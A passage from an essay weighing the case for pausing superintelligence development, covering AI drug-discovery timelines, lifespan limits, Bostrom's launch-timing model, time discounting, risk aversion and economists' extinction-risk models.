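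Rawat's *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* reports that he still spoke of five to ten years in September 2026. He was more guarded in November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that he expected AI to speed up trials and experiments substantially, though they would still take time.

Drug company executives are skeptical. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex, told the Wall Street Journal that his company had used about 50 AI companies to search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly said of the companies that talk about curing all disease, "It would be great for them to cure one." Both sides have a financial interest, since Amodei has shares to sell and the executives may soon have Anthropic as a competitor.

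The executives have a good case against the AI of 2026. Their experience is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which by definition would be far better at research than their scientists. But some delays in medicine don't come from a shortage of intelligence, and those would remain.

### From a discovery to a longer life

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to the industry group PhRMA. Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and then for a molecule that acts on it. This takes four to five years, according to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*. Three phases of trials follow, for which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives figures from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

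| Phase | What it tests | People | Length | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Whether the drug seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Whether it beats the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

So far, AI has most shortened the work done before clinical trials. Novo Nordisk says it used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks, and now needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the work from about 64 weeks to 12. Other large companies report cutting the time to produce a molecule and bring it to trials by up to half. That step takes four to five years, so halving it would save two to two and a half years, leaving most of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug.

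AI can sometimes also shorten trials. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug because AI helped it skip a study to choose the dose. But a trial that follows every patient for a year can't finish in less than a year, and computers can't yet replace such trials. Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, said there are good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins, but not of patients (City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026)).

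Treatments for aging would be the slowest to test. To prove that a drug makes healthy 60-year-olds live longer, researchers would have to wait decades for enough of them to die. Regulators might accept an earlier sign, such as a result from an aging clock, which estimates how old a person's body is from biological measurements. But nobody has yet shown that using a drug to lower a person's score on such a clock lengthens their life.

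Superintelligence could shorten some of these delays. Amodei argued in 2024 that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit. If a drug cured nearly everyone with a fatal cancer, doctors would see the effect within months. A superintelligence could also design hundreds of drugs at once, and hospitals could test them in parallel if they had enough staff and volunteers. Governments can also move faster, as they did when they authorized the first Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

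Treatments then have to reach people. A year after those first authorizations, more than half the world had received a dose of a Covid vaccine, but in the poorest countries fewer than one person in ten had. HIV treatment spread more slowly: effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most people in poor countries who needed them still had none. Cheap pills would spread faster than a treatment that required months in a hospital, and nobody knows which kind superintelligence would invent.

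If trials took three years and worldwide supply another five, the average person would wait most of a decade after the launch. That delay would fit Amodei's forecast, but not a model in which the death rate drops on launch day.

### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

The most advanced test of an AI-designed drug is under way in China. The drug, rentosertib, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that one of the company's AI systems identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule. The trial's lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. The company tested only 78 molecules and finished the early discovery work in 18 months.

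In an earlier trial, 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group (Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). This is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were small, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

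The Phase 3 trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites for 52 weeks, and the company gave the first patient a dose in September 2026. If all goes well, the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase (Insilico Medicine, 2026), which would be late 2029 at the earliest. AI saved this drug two or three years at the beginning, less time than the last stage alone will take.

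No drug discovered by AI had won approval from American or European regulators by late November 2026, according to the online tracker *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026). The next decision, on the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, is due in early 2027. Whether it counts as discovered by AI is debatable, because its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations and aimed at a target that scientists already knew. Psoriasis kills very few people, so approval would do little for life expectancy.

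The number of AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing is growing slowly. In March 2026, researchers counted 129, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most are still in early trials. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a gap between what AI has promised and what it has achieved.

Speed would matter less if AI made drugs much more likely to work. A 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry average, but only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same as other drugs. In more recent but limited data, biotech companies built around AI had a 45% success rate in Phase 2, compared with 29% for the whole industry (PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*). Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, says AI drugs have yet to show a higher success rate because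 too few have finished late-stage trials.

By the FDA's figures, about 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Raising the pass rates for the first two phases to 85% and 45% would bring this to about 10%. Companies would then need about ten candidates for each success instead of sixteen. That would be a large saving and eventually bring more drugs, but each one would still spend years in trials.

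These results show how slowly medicine moves even when AI makes a real contribution, but they can't rule out a sudden acceleration from much more capable systems.

### Twenty more years instead of a thousand

Even if the cures came quickly, they might not make people live much longer. In October 2024, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* that the large gains in life expectancy are over. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that life expectancy had generally risen more slowly since 1990 than before. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow aging itself.

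An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age. If medicine halved everyone's risk, a 68-year-old would have the risk a 60-year-old has now, and people would live only about eight years longer. Adding 20 years would require cutting the risk at every age by more than 80%. Curing cancer alone would add far less than 20 years, because many of the people it saved would soon die of heart disease or a stroke.

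Amodei pointed out in his essay that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to about 75, so doubling it again would be "on trend". This argument is weak because much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and children, who had most of their lives ahead of them. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen rats' lives and some turtles live for 200 years, so nothing in biology fixes the limit at 100.

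Olshansky and colleagues allow for this by making an exception for treatments that slow aging. The two sides therefore disagree less about past trends than about whether such treatments are coming. Past death rates can't settle that, since no human population has taken a drug that slows aging.

Bostrom includes a gain of only 20 years as one of his cases, perhaps because medicine leaves the underlying aging processes alone. People would then have 60 years left on average after a successful launch, so post-launch mortality would be 1/60, or 1.67% a year. If we keep his death rate of 2.5% during the wait and let the launch risk fall by 10% a year, the break-even risk in the timing model is

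(0.025 − 0.0167)/(0.025 + 0.105),

or about 6%, compared with about 19% if people could expect another 1,400 years. A lifespan of 150 years, as in Amodei's essay, would leave the average person about 120 years and put the break-even risk at about 13%. The table gives the best wait in each case.

| Average remaining life after a successful launch | 5% risk today | 10% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
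|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | Launch now | 4.2 years | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 120 years | Launch now | Launch now | 4.2 years | 12.9 years |
| 1,400 years | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |

These waits are probably too short, because a death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. We can't simply put today's actual rate of 0.75% into the formula, since the launch would then appear to raise the death rate to 1.67%. But we can count years of life directly. Suppose everyone who survives the launch lives 20 years longer than she otherwise would have, and a launch today carries a 10% risk. With realistic death rates, a pause is worthwhile if it brings the risk below these levels:

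| Length of pause | If success adds 20 years | If success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Just under 10% | 9.4% |
| 10 years | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| 20 years | 6.9% | No level is low enough |

If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, almost any progress on safety would justify a short pause. Someone who dies during the pause misses those 20 years, but someone killed by a failed launch also loses the rest of her ordinary life. Waiting also lets people live some of that ordinary life before they face the danger, so even a 20-year pause could be worthwhile if the risk of a failed launch were 10%.

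The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on curing aging, which is the part of the medical forecast with the least evidence. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease but not aging should be far more willing to wait than someone who expects it to cure aging too.

### When the cures come years after the launch

Slow trials would postpone the harm from a pause but not prevent it. If the first cures arrived 15 years after the launch, a one-year pause would move their arrival from year 15 to year 16. The delay in cures would not add to next year's deaths, but people whom the cures could have saved would die between years 15 and 16.

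The people who would miss the cures because of a one-year pause are mostly different from those who will die next year. Many are in their sixties and seventies now and may feel well. Most 90-year-olds alive now would die before the cures came, with or without the pause, so it would not shorten their lives.

The lag also leaves the number of victims much the same. With realistic death rates, about 60 million of the people alive today will die in the coming year. In the year after a 15-year lag, about 75 million would, because today's population will be older by then. The break-even risk for a short pause would rise slightly, from about 6% to about 8%, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year and success brings very long lives.

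A 15-year lag between the launch and the cures reduces the total benefit of launching. About 12% of people alive today, or a billion people, would die during the lag even if the launch happened immediately. They would share the danger of the launch and gain nothing from the cures, though they might benefit from superintelligence in other ways.

A pause would delay cures by less if people used it to shorten the lag between the AI's launch and the cures. Governments could set up trial networks, train staff and agree with regulators on what would count as proof that a treatment slows aging. Manufacturers could build spare capacity. If preparation during a two-year pause brought the cures a year sooner after the launch, the pause would delay them by only one year. Much of this preparation would also help with ordinary drugs, so it would have some value even if superintelligence never arrived.

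### What a pause would stop

The loss from a pause also depends on what it forbids. If companies only had to stop training larger general-purpose models, the rentosertib trial would continue, and so would drug companies' work with their own AI. Hospitals could keep using the more than 1,600 AI devices the FDA has authorized, most of them for reading scans. The much broader treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want could slow these specialized systems too, unless it made exceptions for medicine.

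One of Bostrom's readers objected that he offers a false choice between building superintelligence and doing without ambitious technology. The reader thought AI could bring great benefits without the autonomy and generality of a superintelligence. The drug rentosertib partly supports this, since it came from systems that a biotech company built for drug discovery, and its development now depends on trial patients and time.

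Some of the drug companies' scientists say that decades of experience and data give them an advantage over newcomers like Anthropic. Gevorg Grigoryan, co-founder of Generate Biomedicines, says companies will need their own biological data and large-scale experiments as well as computing power. If data and experiments are the main obstacles, biologists could make considerable progress during a pause. Money is also available for this work, as investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery reached $46 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

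The AI companies expect general models to become important in biology. Anthropic has opened its own laboratory and bought two small biotech companies, and OpenAI bought an AI drug-discovery company in October 2026. These investments aren't evidence that general models have already produced better medicines.

A general model can try to read the whole literature on a disease, notice that two fields are studying the same protein, plan an experiment and write the software to analyze the results, which a specialized system for designing molecules can't do. The next generation of general models can improve at each of these tasks. A halt to training would keep these abilities at their current level, although biologists could keep finding new uses for existing models.

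How much general models would improve biology depends on how quickly they can test their ideas. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude could try about 150 ways to correct a fault in a small AI model because each attempt took only half an hour. A biologist may need weeks to grow cells and months to follow mice. A more capable model would choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results.

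Opponents of pausing can reply that this comparison understates what a pause would delay. Existing AI may help companies find more drugs of the usual kind, but curing aging may require a far deeper understanding of the body than any current system or scientist has. If reaching that understanding requires superintelligence, a pause would delay the largest benefit for as long as the pause lasted, even if many ordinary drugs arrived in the meantime.

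The loss from a pause is the difference between what medicine could do with superintelligence and what it could do without it at the same date. If superintelligence would take ten years to bring its cures to the world, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths, in the eleventh year, of people those cures would have saved. But biologists using existing AI would have had ten years to find other ways to save some of those people. If they saved three in ten, the pause would cause 30% fewer deaths.

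This weakens the third premise without refuting it. Medicine would still advance during a pause in frontier development, but unless existing AI could do nearly everything that superintelligence could, some people would die before the treatments they needed arrived.

### If death rates fell before the launch

Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine improved dramatically before superintelligence launched. He uses the version of his timing model in which safety progress slows in stages, and assumes the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as developers have a system they could launch. People would then die no faster during the pause than after a successful launch.

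The table shows his recommended pauses for a system that is ready today and whose risk falls by 5% a year during the stage of moderate progress. The first two rows use a discount rate of 3% a year, so each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before. The third row uses 1.5%.

| Death rate during the pause | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
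| 1 in 1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 1 in 1,400, with less discounting | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

A launch is still worthwhile eventually, even though it no longer lowers the death rate, because Bostrom assumes that life would be better afterward. Many of the pauses in the second row are short because planners who discount the future heavily want that better life soon. Planners who discount it less can wait until the launch is much safer.

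Bostrom notes that the new medicine could justify a longer wait even before it exists. Suppose we became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then mean five years at the present death rate and 45 years at about a tenth of it. The risk of dying before the launch would be about the same as for a wait of just under ten years at today's death rate, and researchers would have 50 years to make superintelligence safe.

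He doubts that this will happen around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because even if slightly weaker systems discovered major treatments, trials and worldwide supply would take years. This is a sensible reason, but if trials would delay those treatments, they would also delay the cures that follow the launch of superintelligence. In his model, those cures take effect at once.

A reader who posts as DaystarEld thinks longevity medicine is the most reasonable alternative to superintelligence and that Bostrom neglects it. Bostrom grants that a breakthrough in longevity medicine could push the best launch date back considerably, but he never estimates how likely one is in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. DaystarEld contrasts this with Bostrom's detailed treatment of safety progress, and argues that the main results depend on an unstated assumption that the chance of greatly extending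 life without superintelligence is close to zero.

This criticism of the paper is fair. In reply, Bostrom added remarks about longevity medicine but no numbers. Whether an estimate would change his conclusions depends on how soon the medical breakthrough came. We can see this by adding a breakthrough to the calculation with realistic death rates. Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and that new medicine will certainly cut the death rate by 90% at a known date.

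| When the breakthrough comes | Best launch date | Chance of living until the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | In about 10 years | 86% |
| In 20 years | In about 10 years | 86% |
| In 5 years | In about 26 years | 93% |

A breakthrough 20 years away wouldn't change the plan, because too many people would die before it came. Waiting for it would lower a person's chance to about 81%. A breakthrough in five years would justify a much longer pause, but drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, so one that soon is very unlikely. At a 20% risk, then, DaystarEld's missing probabilities would probably make little difference.

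A breakthrough would matter more if the launch risk were higher. If that risk is 50% today, the best wait is 17 years without a breakthrough and about 34 years if one comes 20 years from now, although the longer wait would improve a person's chances by less than two percentage points.

The calculation measures only a person's chance of reaching the period after the launch. If ordinary medicine had already given people several hundred years of life, superintelligence would have less to add, and they would have more to lose in a failed launch. The medical breakthrough would therefore strengthen the case for caution more than the table suggests for those who lived to see it.

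### Preserving people until the cures exist

Several of Bostrom's readers asked why he had left out cryonics, which means storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a pause could still receive the cures. One reader said that Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk from AI is also a good argument for cryonics, which might fail but can't kill everyone else.

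Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would justify longer waits for people alive today. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods already preserve people well enough. But almost nobody uses them, and he expects the social obstacles to be formidable. Someone who wakes decades later may find her friends dead and her skills useless.

In the timing model, preservation acts like a lower death rate. If everyone who died during the pause had an even chance of revival, half as many people would be permanently lost. With launch risk falling by 10% a year, the break-even risk for a short pause would then drop from about 6% to about 3%. If only one person in a thousand chose preservation, the break-even risk would hardly change.

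In Bostrom's table, immediate launch is the best choice when the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. A reader objected that this would be absurd if a later superintelligence could probably restore preserved brains. The formula supports this objection if we assume a 90% chance of revival for everyone who died. With Bostrom's death rate, the break-even risk would then fall from 69% to about 14%, and the best wait would be more than a century.

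The evidence for revival is much too weak to support a figure like 90%. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes in 2016 and 2018 to researchers who had preserved a rabbit's brain and then a pig's brain so well that the connections between neurons remained visible under an electron microscope. But their method uses a chemical fixative that permanently prevents the tissue from functioning. To bring back a person preserved this way, someone would have to reconstruct her mind from the structure of her brain, perhaps in a computer, and not everyone would accept the result as the same person. Ordinary cryonics aims to keep the original tissue usable, but nobody has revived a human or any other mammal from long-term cryonic storage.

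Most people also die without a preservation team nearby, and the brain starts to decay within hours. The organizations that store preserved people would have to survive the entire pause, and an AI launch that killed everyone alive would almost certainly destroy those in storage too. Cryonics therefore gives people alive today a reason to fund research and perhaps to sign up, but for now it barely reduces the loss of life from a pause.

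## How to value a small chance of a very long life

The fifth premise of the argument against pausing is that it makes sense to add up gains and losses, both across people and across the years of a life. Most of the calculations so far have counted every year of life equally, however far off it is and however many came before it, though many people don't value their own lives that way. If every year counts equally, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, so even a small chance of living that long can outweigh the near certainty of an ordinary old age.

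### Counting later years for less

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, which is caring less about a year of life simply because it is further away. People might also prefer earlier years because they could die before the later ones, but his model already accounts for that risk through death rates.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life counts for half as much if it is 23 years away, and for only 5% as much if it is a century away. Someone who expects 40 more years then has the equivalent of about 18 years lived now, and someone who expects 1,400 has the equivalent of about 33. If ρ is the discount rate, launching superintelligence now is better than never launching it when

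P < 1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ).

The limit on the launch risk is 97% when every year counts equally. It falls to 61% at a discount rate (ρ) of 1.5%, about 44% at 3%, and 32% at 5%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, a 3% rate lowers the limit from 33% to 15%.

Discounting usually has much less effect on a temporary pause. The break-even risk becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the break-even risk from 18.6% to 15.1% and, for a 50% starting risk, lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. With realistic death rates, the best wait rises from about 17 years to a little over 18. Discounting makes waiting more attractive because waiting postpones the danger, and later harms count for less.

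Discounting lengthens the best wait much more when safety progress is slow. Without discounting, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should launch at once. At a 3% discount rate they should wait 29 years, and if the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 142 years, longer than anyone alive today can expect to live.

Pure time preference is common, but it is hard to defend as a judgment about what is good for a person. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 20-year-old's year of life at 70 counts for less than a quarter as much as her present one, although she will enjoy or suffer it just as much when it comes. A planner who uses this rate favors her present self over her older self. But if the planner doesn't discount at all, he may impose a risk of death on her for the sake of centuries that she herself cares little about.

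### If life after the launch is better

Discounting can have the opposite effect if life after the launch is better as well as longer. The table, calculated from Bostrom's formula and death rates, gives the best wait when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Discount rate | A year after launch is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
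| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

In the first column, impatient people wait longer because they would rather face the danger later, and life after the launch would be no better from day to day. In the other two columns, waiting also postpones a better life, which impatient people dislike. With a 3% discount rate, the effect of impatience reverses when a year after the launch is about 23% better than a year now.

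There is a limit to the risk people should accept to start the new life at once, however good it might be. A better life gives them more reason to hurry, but also more to lose if they die in the launch. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the break-even risk can't exceed 34%. If the risk starts at 50%, it is therefore worth waiting about three and a half years, even for a life a million times better.

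It is hard to say whether "twice as good" is realistic. On the usual QALY scale, a year in full health scores 1, the maximum. Curing every disease would therefore greatly help someone in constant pain but wouldn't improve the daily life of a healthy 30-year-old. To make her life twice as good, superintelligence would have to bring something besides health, such as freedom from dull work, greater wealth or experiences that nobody has had yet.

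### A coin flip for twice the life

Suppose someone offers you a coin flip. Your remaining life doubles if it lands heads, and you die immediately if it lands tails. The flip leaves your life expectancy unchanged, yet Bostrom thinks few people would accept it, even if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life. People who refuse are risk-averse over lifespan, meaning they value each further year less than the one before.

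He represents this with a standard formula from economics,

U(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where x is the number of years and γ is the curvature, a measure of how quickly extra years lose value. When γ is zero, every year is worth the same. Health economists have fitted such curves to people's preferences about length of life, and typically find that value rises with the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom takes 0.74 as his middle case, so γ is 0.26. Among his sources is a 2006 study by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, who found that a power curve predicted people's choices best.

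With this curvature, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, instead of 35 times. Without discounting, the now-or-never limit falls only from 97% to 93%. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which the value of a life approaches a ceiling as it gets longer. With that curve, the limit is about 85%, again without discounting.

To find the best time to launch, he combines the curvature of 0.26 with a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good afterward. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21%. Without the curvature, the best wait is 6.7 years and the risk at launch is 25%. Starting risks of 80%, 95% and 99% lead to longer waits but almost the same risk at launch, between 21% and 22%. If safety progress is very slow, with a 50% risk falling by 1% a year, the best wait is 4.4 years and the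 risk at launch is 48%.

Even a risk-averse person may have reason to accept a one-in-five chance of death, because anyone who dies during a pause also misses the long life. However, Bostrom's death rate overstates the danger of waiting. With realistic death rates and his other assumptions unchanged, the best wait is about 12 years and the risk at launch is about 14%.

The curvature may also be too low. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin flip, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of living twice as long. Most people who refuse the first gamble would probably refuse the second. The next table lists the largest risk of death a person would accept to double her remaining life from 40 years to 80, and the largest launch risk she should then accept for 1,400 years, if the same curve describes her preferences and she doesn't discount.

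| Largest risk accepted for 80 years | Largest risk accepted for 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 50% | 97% |

People who would accept no more than a 5% risk of dying to get 40 extra years aren't being unreasonable. If they value much longer lives in the same way, 1,400 years is worth only about 30% more to them than the 40 they already expect. A successful launch is then worth about 12 ordinary years to them, so they have little reason to hurry.

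Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% launch risk, but they would have to be far more cautious to do so. On the same curve, someone that cautious would also refuse a 1-in-500 chance of dying in return for 40 more years. People who refuse the 1% risk more likely have other reasons, such as not believing that anyone can deliver the 1,400 years.

These figures stretch the evidence a long way. The studies concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody has ever chosen between 40 years and 1,400. Bostrom may also be counting one attitude twice. A person who seems to care little about the last ten years of a long life may be risk-averse, or she may be discounting those years because they are far away. If part of the measured curvature is really impatience, adding a 3% discount rate on top makes the model too cautious. If the values of extra centuries fall faster than those of extra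 decades, it isn't cautious enough. (Some people hold that seventy years or so is all anyone needs.)

### More money is different from more life

Economists have also calculated how much extinction risk people should accept for the benefits of AI, and some of their answers are far lower than Bostrom's. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) models a government that can use a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, says he made up the 1% and that 10% growth is an optimistic assumption about AI.

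To weigh growth against survival, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a further 10% rise in consumption benefits them less, while a year of life becomes worth more. In this model, the government should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk.

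How soon that happens depends on curvature again, but here curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At a curvature of 1, a 10% raise adds the same amount to a billionaire's welfare as to a cleaner's. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however wealthy a person becomes.

| Curvature over consumption | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
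|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the government should never switch the AI on for any of these curvatures. The size of the population makes no difference, because everyone who would die in a catastrophe would otherwise share in the growth.

The ceiling on welfare also limits how much risk economic gains could justify. With a curvature of 2, infinite wealth would make a year of an average American's life only 17% better than today. Nobody with those preferences should accept a risk above 14% for it, even if the wealth arrived at once. A 17% improvement is also too small to offset discounting, which reduces the value by about 23% on Bostrom's figures. His scenario in which life becomes twice as good must therefore depend mostly on things that money can't buy.

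Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens life. He points out that this gain is in the same units as the risk, so the falling value of extra consumption doesn't reduce it. Lower death rates can therefore make large extinction risks acceptable, even at a high curvature. Suppose AI left everyone's consumption unchanged but halved the death rate in Bostrom's now-or-never model, from 2.5% to 1.25% a year. People could expect to live twice as long, and launching would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%, or below 23% with a 3% discount rate. Both limits are the same whether curvature over consumption is 1 or 3.

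Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the most cautious results. They compare a world where consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where an AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the takeover kills everyone immediately. With a 3% discount rate, a planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% if the curvature is 1. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but the table it refers to gives 0.28%.)

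Curvature alone cannot explain a fall from 45% to 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, life is then already more than 99% as good as it could ever be, so even explosive growth can improve it very little. Under their assumptions, a year of life is also worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

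We can repeat their calculation with Jones's value for a year of life and leave everything else the same.

| Curvature over consumption | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The revised limits are still well below the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. At curvatures of 1.5 and 2, they are also far below the 44% he would get with the same discount rate. The main remaining difference between the models is that in Growiec and Prettner's, AI makes people richer without making them live longer. They accept that the case for the gamble would be stronger if AI also reduced other dangers to life.

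We therefore can't use curvature over consumption to estimate curvature over length of life. A second million dollars adds less to a person's life than the first because she has already bought the things she most wanted. But she will need food, friends and something to do just as much next year as she does this year, and an extra year of life lets her have them again. She might tire of living after three centuries, but her attitude to money is poor evidence of that. We also can't use a curvature of 1.5 in Bostrom's formula, because at 1 or above, immediate death becomes infinitely bad, and a person would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of it for any number of extra years. People who cross a road to buy an ice cream don't have such preferences, since they accept a small risk of death for a minor benefit.

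It also matters whose risk aversion a planner uses. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to this kind of risk. People who have founded companies despite a high chance of failure may sincerely think a 20% risk is a good bet, and be wrong about what most people would choose.

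### What people pay to avoid small risks

Economists estimate how much people value survival from what they pay for safer cars and the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. They express the result as the value of a statistical life. Jones uses a figure of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American, which means that such a person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death.

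We can apply the same rate to AI without giving any weight to future generations. Lowering the launch risk by one percentage point would then be worth $100,000 to her, or two and a half years of average consumption. If lost income were the only cost of a pause, she should give up a year's consumption to lower the risk by 0.4 points.

Shulman and Thornley (2024) ask how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, and Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Growiec and Prettner, who cite both, calculate what a planner would pay to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a curvature of 1, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. At that growth rate, people would return to today's standard of living in about seven years, so even this payment would only delay progress by that long.

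All this supports spending far more on AI safety than the world does now. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that only about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Even if the risk is 1%, a thousandth of the population's yearly consumption would be a very small price for noticeably reducing it. The case for pausing is less direct, because a pause would lead to deaths as well as cost money. Valuing each life at $10 million scales up the loss from a catastrophe and the loss from deaths during the pause equally, so the figure cancels out when we compare the two.

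Economists derive the $10 million figure from risks of around one in ten thousand, and it becomes misleading at a risk of 20%. Multiplying $10 million by 20% gives $2 million, which is more than an average American would consume in 40 years. She can't pay that much, and each dollar she gives up makes the next one harder to spare. Under Jones's assumptions, removing a 20% risk of death would be worth 55% of her consumption for life if her utility function has a curvature of 2, or 70% if it has a curvature of 1, whereas simple multiplication would give 120%.

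When someone asks her to accept the risk, multiplication understates the reward she would need. It suggests that she should face a 20% chance of death if the reward is a little more than double her present consumption. At a curvature of 1, she would need about four and a half times as much. At a curvature of 2, no amount of money would be enough, although she might still accept a slightly more dangerous job for a modest raise. A company therefore can't justify a large launch risk by showing that people accept small risks for pay.

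The ordinary figures also leave out how much parents care whether their children survive. If a worker dies in a dangerous job, her children will probably live, but a failed AI launch would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner note that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, partly because a person can leave descendants behind. A total that includes everyone alive today already counts the children's deaths, but a parent deciding for herself would want much more than the usual compensation.

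Extra years of life can compensate a person for a risk of death even when money can't. If she has 40 years left and values every year equally, a 20% risk of immediate death is worth taking when success would give her more than 50 remaining years. If each added year is worth less to her than the one before, at Bostrom's curvature of 0.26, she would need about 54. If she is one of the cautious people who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to double their remaining life, she would need about 800 years, which only a cure for aging could give her.

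## Why the old and the young should want different dates

The fifth premise of the argument against pausing also involves adding up gains and losses across people. The calculations so far have mostly used the same average chance of dying during a pause for everyone. But an 80-year-old American is about 65 times as likely to die in the next year as a 20-year-old, so a pause that is good for one can be bad for the other.

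### What people of each age need from a pause

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and governments are considering a one-year pause. The earlier rule for how far a pause must lower the launch risk also works for one person. If q is her own chance of dying during the year, the risk must fall by at least

(1 − 0.2) × q/(1 − q).

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the death rate, q, for every age. The last two columns below are new calculations from those rates and do not appear in that paper or in Bostrom's work. The final column assumes that the launch risk falls by 10% a year and that people live 1,400 years on average after a successful launch.

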